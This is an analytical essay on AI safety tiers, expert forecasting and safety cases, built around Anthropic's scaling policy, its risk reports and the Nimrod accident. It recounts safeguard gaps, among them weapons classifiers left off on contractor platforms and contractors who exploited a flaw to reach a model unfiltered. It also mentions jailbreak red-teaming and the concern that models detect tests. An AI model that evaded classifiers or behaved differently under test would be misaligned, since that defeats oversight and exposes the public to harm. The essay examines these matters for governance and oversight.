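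For AI, this method would calibrate the judges instead of the tiers, which nobody can calibrate. Developers could quite easily write suitable questions, such as how many hours a red team will need to get past the next classifier, or how many banned users will be back within a month. An expert who answers these well has earned some trust on safeguards and on how persistent banned users are.

It is harder to justify trusting experts' judgements about catastrophes. Cooke's tests compare performance on some calibration questions with performance on others, and analysts can rarely check the answers to the target questions themselves. Colson and Cooke consider the method ideal for quantities like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which can be measured in principle and may already have been measured in other organisms. They also note that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome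 depends heavily on people's behaviour, as the number of attacks does. Catastrophes are also rare, so estimates of their probability take a long time to test. If one expert puts the annual chance of a disaster at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, it would take about 200 years without a disaster to reject the higher figure with 95% confidence.

### What experts have estimated about AI

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), the largest study of this kind on biological weapons, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

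The experts then imagined that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept model weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. That is encouraging for safeguard tiers, but the estimate covers all the measures together, including the screening law, so it doesn't show how much the AI companies' measures would achieve.

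The experts had also underestimated what AI could already do. Most thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

A later survey collected predictions that could be checked against the results of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The main outcome was the share who completed three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 people predicted before they saw the results. Thirty of them were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

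| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work and did worst, although the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. Cooke's method needs questions of this kind, and the result suggests that a developer should not give biologists extra weight on them merely because they are biologists.

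The survey also shows that people who predict a trial well can still disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. Parry and colleagues asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median was 0.18% and the middle half ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, still about a 70-fold range. The range narrowed further after people saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, but some of that may be people moving towards the group.

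The research organisation SaferAI has tried to link AI test scores to real cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes its pilot, in which the researchers told experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. The experts then estimated the chance if the criminals had a model that could solve a given hacking puzzle. They discussed the puzzles in two separate groups. For the second-hardest puzzle, the three remaining members of one group gave final estimates of between 55% and 60%, while the two in the other both chose 33%.

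Both groups had seen the same material. One reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a great deal. The other thought that real malware work is much messier than a puzzle. A developer who had consulted only one group would have seen its members agree closely and might have mistaken this agreement for accuracy.

SaferAI's larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers nine kinds of attack. For a ransomware attack on a smaller company, nine experts estimated each part of the attack, discussed their answers and estimated again. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage done, than about an attacker's chance of completing each step. This may be partly because probabilities, unlike these quantities, cannot exceed 100%. Still,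 the uplift calculation also relies on judgement for the number of attempts and the damage, so experts may disagree most about its least certain inputs.

To cover the other eight attacks, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts. On the ransomware attack, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the model's did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree.

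AI forecasters have improved since then. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten bots finished statistically level with ten professional forecasters. But a forecast for a tier is conditional, because it estimates how much harm will follow if certain safeguards are in place. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that, about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that researchers are still working out how to measure the forecasters' progress.

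### How forecasts of AI progress fared

Experts also help to decide which capabilities need a tier and how soon its safeguards must be ready. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

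Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario. They later revised this estimate to about 75%.

Developers cannot reliably correct for these errors by assuming that dangerous capabilities will arrive sooner than experts expect. Adjusting every expert estimate upwards would have improved the forecasts of test scores but worsened those for the laboratory trial, where forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices. The errors do support preparing safeguards early, since having a tier ready too soon is usually a smaller mistake than having it ready only after the capability arrives.

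### From judgements to ranked categories

Many organisations turn expert judgements into ranks using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order even when every judgement entered into it is correct.

One of his examples has only two levels on each side. Probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard that is high on both scales gets a High rating, one that is high on a single scale gets Medium, and the rest get Low. The actual risk is probability times severity. Cox considered hazards whose probability and severity add up to 0.75, so that the more severe ones are rarer. Three such hazards might be:

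| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Rating | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

The lowest-rated hazard carries more than twice the risk of either of the others. Every Low hazard of this kind is riskier than every Medium one, so an organisation that dealt with the Medium hazards first would do worse than one that chose at random.

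AI harms may well follow this pattern, with frequent small frauds at one end and very rare catastrophes at the other. The main AI frameworks set their tiers by capability thresholds rather than a simple grid like Cox's, but the problem can arise whenever people sort risks by cutoffs on separate scales. They can avoid it by estimating the numbers, multiplying them and only then sorting the results. That requires estimates of the quantities on which SaferAI's experts disagreed most, and if their ranges are wide enough, nobody may know which of two risks is larger.

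### What experts can defensibly supply

Experts are most useful for finding routes to harm that a tier's designers overlooked, because this depends little on how well calibrated the experts are. A red team can often test a new way around a safeguard once someone has suggested it. Kahneman and Klein recommend a premortem, in which the members of a team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, spend two minutes writing down why, and then take turns reading out their reasons, starting with the leader. People find more faults when they assume the plan has failed, and the exercise makes it easier to voice doubts about a plan that the organisation has already committed to. Before a release, a developer could ask its staff and outside experts to imagine that someone had used the model to cause a disaster despite its safeguards.

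Experts can also rank safeguards if they compare them on the same model and have had feedback on similar comparisons. An experienced red-teamer's view that one set of filters will be harder to beat than another deserves some weight, and a test can confirm it. A ranking of whole categories of catastrophe is much less well supported.

Point estimates are defensible where analysts have scored the experts on closely similar questions, such as how long the next filter will withstand attack. For the frequency of catastrophes, a range reflects the uncertainty better, and it can be enough for a decision. If an outbreak would kill 100,000 people, the 200-fold range for its probability, from 0.005% to 1% a year, gives an expected toll of between 5 and 1,000 deaths a year. A tier that prevented a tenth of them would save between half a life and 100 lives a year on average. If saving half a life a year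 is enough to justify the tier, the developer can adopt it without knowing where in the range the true probability lies.

If the tier is worthwhile only when the risk is near the top of the range, the median of 0.3% doesn't settle whether it is justified. Both of the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys produced that median, but their agreement doesn't confirm it. None of the forecasters had a track record on events of this kind, and people who have read the same literature can agree and still be wrong.

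## Safety cases in place of fixed lists of safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is meant to show outsiders where the argument relies on judgements about attackers and catastrophes, because those judgements are less harmful when outsiders can see them. Anthropic has moved from fixed lists of safeguards towards such arguments since 2023, so its policy is a useful record of what a developer gains and loses by the change.

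### From checklist to argument

An assessor with a compliance checklist asks whether the developer has done each item. An assessor with a safety case asks whether the developer's reasons support the conclusion about this particular system. Suppose a checklist requires a classifier that screens requests about biological weapons. The developer installs one and ticks the box. In a safety case, the same classifier is one step in an argument:

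| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A novice cannot get sustained help with a biological weapon from this chatbot |
| Argument | A classifier screens every request, and getting past it takes longer than novices will persist |
| Evidence | Ten testers spent 100 hours each trying, and none got sustained help |
| Rebuttal | Some requests may reach the model without passing through the classifier |
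| Answer | Engineers sent test requests by every route into the model, and the classifier blocked them all |

A rebuttal is a reason why the claim could be false even though the evidence is sound. Here, the testers' 1,000 hours provide no evidence about a route that the classifier does not cover. Under a fixed list, the developer would have met the requirement whether or not such a route existed.

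A safety case can also include safeguards invented after the standard was written. The uplift calculation by Clymer and colleagues is a quantitative safety case. But judging a case takes skill, and competent assessors may disagree about whether its argument is good enough. A developer can also leave out an important rebuttal, which is harder to notice than a skipped item on a checklist.

### Judging tiers by the uncertainty they remove

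Safety arguments are harder to rank than lists of safeguards, because there are no items to count. In 2014, John McDermid, the safety researcher who wanted a study of integrity levels, proposed judging a standard by whether each higher level removes more uncertainty about the system. This test works for both arguments and lists, and it needs no accident data, since assessors can compare what they know before and after the required work.

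Suppose a developer has two tiers. Tier 2 requires a classifier on the public chatbot and 60 test attacks. Tier 3 requires 600 test attacks, a check of every way to access the model, and a test of how quickly banned users return. The classifier blocks every attack in both sets of tests.

| Open question | After Tier 2's work | After Tier 3's work |
|---|---|---|
| Does the classifier cover every route? | Known for the public chatbot only | Known for all routes |
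| What share of attacks like those tested gets through? | 0 to 5% | 0 to 0.5% |
| How soon does a banned user return? | Unknown | 1 to 3 days |
| How many people will attack? | Unknown | Unknown |

The percentages are 95% bounds from the 3/n rule. Tier 3 passes McDermid's test on the first three questions but doesn't help answer the fourth. Passing the first three still has some value. If as many as 1,000 people a year each made one attack like those tested, Tier 2's evidence would be consistent with an average of up to 50 successes a year, and Tier 3's with up to 5.

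Removing uncertainty is different from removing risk, though. If 240 of the 600 attacks had succeeded, the developer would have learned a lot from Tier 3's work, but the findings would have been bad. Assessors can also feel more certain without knowing more, such as when an estimate comes from a panel of experts. A fair test therefore needs questions with known answers. The developer could secretly switch off the classifier on a few routes in a test copy of the system and see what each tier's checks find. If Tier 2's checks found three gaps out of ten and Tier 3's found nine, that would be good evidence that the higher tier gives better assurance, though it would not show how much harm either tier prevents.

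### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until the company knew more about the models that would need them. When Anthropic (2026) replaced the scheme, it said that staff had built stronger safeguards under it, including better classifiers, because launches depended on them.

Some of the early details had little justification. The 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer, meant to ensure that tests gave warning well before a larger model reached a threshold. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain were never designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It also completed one round of tests three days late, but that breach was trivial. The buffer was a more serious problem because nobody knew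 how to justify such a precise number.

Version 2.0 dropped the buffer in October 2024. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the new ASL-3 requirements as more "outcome-focused", because they stated what the safeguards had to achieve instead of prescribing technical measures. These outcomes were results such as resisting intensive red-teaming, not observed rates of harm. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and, drawing on safety cases, required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

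That change put the burden of proof on the developer, and this mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 for its new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. Anthropic had not found that the model had reached the threshold for helping novices with weapons, but it could no longer rule that out. Anthropic's rules at the time also required it to confirm in a follow-up assessment that the model needed no stronger safeguards.

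The precaution was reasonable. Treating an uncertain model as dangerous is the safer mistake when the safeguards are manageable, and Anthropic later described the burden of ASL-3 on its operations as reasonable. But the developer still decides what the safeguards must withstand. Earlier the same month, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than a theft. That argument is sensible, but it does little to address the risk that a thief passes the weights on.

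By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its thresholds did not work as it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to get a better answer, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

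Anthropic therefore switched to strong arguments for future models in version 3.0. In Appendix B of version 3.4, it says it found specific lists "overly rigid" and prefers to state which attackers an argument should cover. For known chemical and biological weapons, the argument would probably need to show that jailbreaks are hard to sustain and that the company takes precautions against opportunistic theft. For novel weapons, the argument would also have to hold against well-funded teams. Cotra (2026) still treated version 3.4 as the latest in November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

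Version 3.0 also dropped Anthropic's promise to meet the full standard whatever its competitors did. Critics and defenders should judge this change separately from the move to arguments, because a company could ask for arguments instead of lists and still bind itself to stop if its argument failed. Anthropic said that governments had been slow to act and that no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone, reasons that have little to do with the merits of arguments over lists. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the rewrite, adds that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work.

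*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), assesses what Anthropic still commits to do on its own. According to the paper, Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections at the weapons thresholds. At the threshold for sabotage by AI systems, it will describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring. At the threshold for automated research, it will pursue goals from a public roadmap that it calls ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's firmest commitment to particular safeguards therefore covers the dangers for which it already has a list, while for less familiar dangers it mainly commits to disclosing information and working towards its goals.

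Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

### The weapons argument in August 2026

Anthropic now publishes its arguments every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August presents its argument about misaligned AI, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, as eight numbered claims, some with supporting claims. The part on chemical and biological weapons is less formal. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic rated the risk low for both known and novel weapons, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones.

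The evidence for those ratings, in the report and the documents around it, is of four kinds:

| Kind | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Classifiers, access controls and weight security obstruct an attacker | Misuse takes more effort |
| Test | Biology tests, trials with people, red-teaming, rewards for finding jailbreaks | What the model can do, and how hard the safeguards are to beat |
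| Judgement | Whether a model could replace scarce specialists; how likely a gap was to cause harm; the overall rating | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Field observation | Contractors' conversations, a misused access key, misuse that staff detected | Whether the safeguards were running, and some of what people tried |

The most informative field observation comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which reports that the blocking classifiers did not cover the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the reviewers who might have noticed the gap never received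 the traffic.

Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search the conversations for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which contractors deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk.

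The search is reassuring about ordinary contractors but is weaker evidence about a determined attacker. Anthropic wrote that such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That role would also have given an attacker a ready excuse for asking dangerous questions. If staff drew their 30 conversations from the 378, finding nothing wrong is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 34 concerning ones among the 378. Reading them all would have taken little more effort and settled the question, at least for the conversations that Sonnet 5 flagged.

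The gap is also a real example of the rebuttal in the chatbot example. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, while the gap was still open, and later admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. An engineer with a list of every route into the model might have found the gap in a week, which is a reason to keep some checklists inside safety cases.

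A second incident on the same platforms showed a different weakness. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key, and for about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic did not notice the access until it received an outside tip, and then cut it off within 90 minutes.

For novel weapons, the argument depends more on judgement. Anthropic decided that its Mythos 5 model had not reached the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The Next Web points out that, until May 2026, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" such attackers. Anthropic then reworded it to cover models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists. Mythos 5 seems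 to meet the old wording but, in Anthropic's judgement, not the new one.

There is a good argument for the new wording. If a shortage of experts stops people from making new weapons, a model that replaces experts removes the obstacle, while one that only helps them may not. But Anthropic did not base the threshold on a measurement of harm. In an outside review of the later Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that Anthropic's conclusion about the novel-weapons threshold relied heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The most recent new automated test MCNAIR knew of for this threshold dated from May. Human studies are probably the better guide to whether a model can replace a specialist, but Anthropic has already found that its models can outpace them.

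Reports of misuse fill little of this gap. Anthropic (2026) described operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. With one exception, the misuse did not involve its Fable or Mythos-class models. That may be because attackers rarely got access to those models, because the safeguards deterred them, or because nobody detected their misuse.

### A threshold met by expectation

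In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met another of its thresholds, for automated research. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. Anthropic had rewritten this threshold in April and again in July, and it acknowledges that a workable definition has been hard to find.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the decision through Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. On November 2 it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its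 overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

These statements are consistent, because the policy allows Anthropic to act on an acceleration that it expects. Waiting for proof would be a poor rule, because benchmark results show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had recognized an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast, and Anthropic did not identify the future models in the filing or state how much acceleration it expected from them.

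Others had already reached different conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen an unredacted version of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

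The zone of ambiguity therefore remained after the move from fixed lists of safeguards to safety cases. A safety case lets people see what they disagree about, such as whether 1.97 is close enough to two and how far to trust a forecast, but it can't make the evidence clearer.

METR's review came out five days before Anthropic's decision, so it did not examine it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must get an outside review when a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out information that readers would need to judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic treated the threshold as met because of what it expected, and had not said that any released model crossed it, so it is debatable when the duty to get a review begins. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's website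 by November 12. Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and that more reports would follow.

### The danger of arguing for safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised the best-known objection to safety cases in 2011. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read ambiguous results in its favour. A more elaborate case can make this confirmation bias worse by giving its writers more evidence that seems impressive. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft that exploded in 2006, had a safety case whose writers assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Leveson recommended that engineers instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

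Anthropic writes its own safety cases and profits from the models it approves, so the objection applies with some force. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk very low and overlooked 50,000 people's access, as Leveson would predict. But in the August report, according to The Next Web, it raised its rating for misaligned AI from very low to low even though it thought its arguments probably still supported very low. This is evidence against the objection, because a company that only wanted reassurance would have kept the lower rating.

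One reply to Leveson is that a good safety case must include rebuttals to its own argument. Anthropic lists four limitations of its case about misaligned AI, including that models may detect tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also had a Claude model with access to internal messages and documents criticise the draft, and published the review. Claude wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had redacted an important incident in full. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. These steps are useful, but a developer can only answer the rebuttals it has thought of, and a reviewer it built may miss the same problems.

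A stronger reply is to have people with no stake in the case review it. Version 3.4 requires that outside reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic and not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. They see a nearly complete report, get 30 days to comment, and may publish their disagreements. Anthropic also commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its procedures, but that review does not judge whether Anthropic's arguments are right.

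Outside review has already had an effect. After asking Anthropic more than two dozen questions and reading a draft of the company's internal review, METR (2026) found that the automated-research section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's staff had presumably found the section convincing, or at least good enough to send out. METR published two versions of its review, one of the section as first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

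The weapons argument has had less of this scrutiny. METR's reviews of the February and August reports covered automated research. Version 3.4 doesn't require an outside review of the weapons section until a model crosses the threshold for automated research, unless Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. The Trust had not asked by the time The Next Web wrote about the August report. Tying the weapons review to that threshold is odd, because a model could help someone make a weapon long before it doubled the pace of AI research.

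Reviewers who read only a finished case can also miss what it leaves out. The report did not mention the contractor platforms, for example, so nobody could have learned about them by reading it. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic has no veto over their findings. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), it has since embedded evaluators from SecureBio and Accenture as well. People with this access can look for routes that the writers of the case missed, which is closer to what Leveson wanted.

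The public gains less than the evaluators do. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason because faster progress is one of the dangers, and METR disclosed what kinds of evidence were missing. Relying on METR's judgement is better than relying on Anthropic's, but readers still can't check the reasoning themselves.

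### What still needs calibration

A safety case still needs calibration, because its main claim is about what will happen when people use the system. But it divides that claim into parts, some of which the developer can check now. Engineers can check from their own systems whether the classifier covers all traffic. They can also measure how long red-teamers take to find a jailbreak, and in October Anthropic completed a roadmap goal to improve its testing of this. The remaining parts are mostly those that experts had to guess in the uplift calculation, such as how many people will try and what the damage will be.

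Anthropic's ratings make those remaining parts hard to dispute because they have no numbers attached. Anthropic changed its February assessment of the weapons risk from very low to low, and nobody can tell whether that correction was too large or too small. If very low had meant less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and low less than 1 in 1,000, outsiders could compare those figures with other estimates and ask what about the contractor platforms justified a tenfold change. They could do this even though confirming the figures from experience would take too long to be useful.

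The developer could also write down in advance what would make it withdraw the case. For the weapons argument, this might be one jailbreak that works for a week, any route without a classifier, or a single confirmed case of serious help to an attacker. Anthropic revised its rating after finding the gap, so it does respond to such evidence. But a rule set beforehand would prevent it from deciding after each discovery how much that discovery matters.

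*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that legislation should require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just applied a stricter test to his own company. CyberScoop reported on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed its newest model by six weeks because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for a more capable model. Anthropic held back the release because the argument for its safety had failed, which is what a good tier should require. But Anthropic has not published the standard that the classifiers missed. If it releases the model in January without doing so, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether it improved the classifiers or lowered the standard.

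## How tiers without feedback become ritual

A company can publish safety arguments, pass its audits and meet its deadlines without reducing risk. Critics expect this to happen when tiers lack outcome data, even if everyone involved is sincere. They call the result ritual, meaning safety activity that continues and reassures people whether or not it reduces risk.

### From invisible results to visible work

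Suppose a developer puts a tier of safeguards on a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and no attack follows. The head of the safeguards team can't tell whether the safeguards prevented an attack or nobody tried. She still has to judge her staff, so she uses what she can see, such as how many red-team exercises they ran and whether their reports were on time. Staff who want a good review run more exercises, even if a few slow and difficult ones would find more flaws. Executives then take a complete set of reports as a sign that the model is safe. An engineer who suspects that some traffic bypasses the filter finds no section in the report for such doubts, and a year without attacks seems to prove him wrong. He drops the matter, so the problem he suspected is missing from next year's reports too.

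The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described parts of this process in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. These structures make an organisation look legitimate, which brings it money and support. An organisation whose results are hard to measure can protect that legitimacy by keeping its formal structure separate from its daily work and avoiding close inspection, which might reveal the mismatch.

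Michael Power, an accounting professor, applied similar ideas to auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often cannot judge the quality of teaching or medical care directly, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling quality. The organisation responds by producing records that auditors can check. Sometimes these records have little to do with the real work, or producing them takes over the real work, but a clean audit still reassures people.

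Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) is about plans for disasters that nobody has experience of handling, such as an enormous oil spill at sea. Clarke called these plans "fantasy documents" because they rest on hopeful assumptions and serve mainly to persuade people that experts have the danger under control. In *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (2015), Dekker and Pitzer use the same term for many completed audits, safety cases and probability calculations, which can quickly go out of date as the real system changes. More paperwork can also make dangers harder to find. BP warned in 2008 that it had too many risk processes to manage effectively, two years before the Macondo oil well blew out and killed 11 people.

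Clarke's account fits the highest AI tiers uncomfortably well, since they are plans for catastrophes that have never happened. But such plans are not always fantasies, because developers can test parts of them, such as whether a classifier blocks a request, even if they cannot test whether the whole tier would prevent an epidemic.

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish the activities organisations carry out in the name of safety from the prevention of injury. They argue that these activities are primarily a performance and only partly meant to prevent injury. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post that criticises their scheme, lists the scheme's four kinds of safety work: affirming that safety matters, proving safety to outsiders, setting rules, and changing the work environment. For an AI developer, publishing a risk report proves safety to outsiders,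 and installing a classifier changes the work environment.

In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on the first three kinds and had trouble getting physical changes made. Many could not state an objective for their tasks. This is more direct evidence for the critics than an account of a disaster, because it describes ordinary work. But it does not establish that the work was useless, since people can do something helpful without being able to explain why.

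### Activities that cannot give bad news

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for cases where a safety activity makes people more confident that a system is safe without giving them good reason to be. They find it both in past accidents and in everyday safety work.

The value of an activity as evidence depends on how differently it would turn out for a safe system and an unsafe one. Suppose a manager thinks there is an 80% chance that a model's safeguards are adequate, and then commissions an audit. By Bayes' rule, a pass should change her confidence as follows:

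| Audit | Adequate safeguards that pass | Inadequate safeguards that pass | Her confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that the documents are complete | 99% | 95% | 81% |
| Tries to defeat the safeguards | 90% | 20% | 95% |

A pass on the document audit should raise her confidence that the safeguards are adequate by one percentage point. If it leaves her 95% sure, she is probatively blind, because she is treating the pass as if inadequate safeguards would probably have failed the audit. This is a mistake even though the audit may be accurate in everything it reports and the auditors may be honest and careful.

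### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 was flying a surveillance mission over Afghanistan with 14 people on board. Eleven minutes after refuelling in mid-air, the crew reported a fire warning from the bomb bay. They turned towards Kandahar, but radio contact ended five minutes after the first warning, and the pilot of another aircraft then reported that the Nimrod had exploded. No one survived (Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

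The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, entered a compartment low in the fuselage and caught fire on a duct that carried very hot air. Manufacturers had created this danger in stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, added a cooling system fed by it in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

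The Nimrod's safety case was meant to find such dangers. It took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence company, was the independent adviser.

The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what these three organisations did. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and deliberately did not disclose the scale of this when it handed over the work in 2004. The open hazards included H73, the fire risk from the hot duct. QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The project team did not read the reports carefully,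 and later classified H73 as tolerable.

The safety case also contained factual errors about the aircraft, which the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* now uses as a warning:

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| The compartment had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| Crews used the hot duct only while starting the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight |
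| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

If the leak figure applied to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night.

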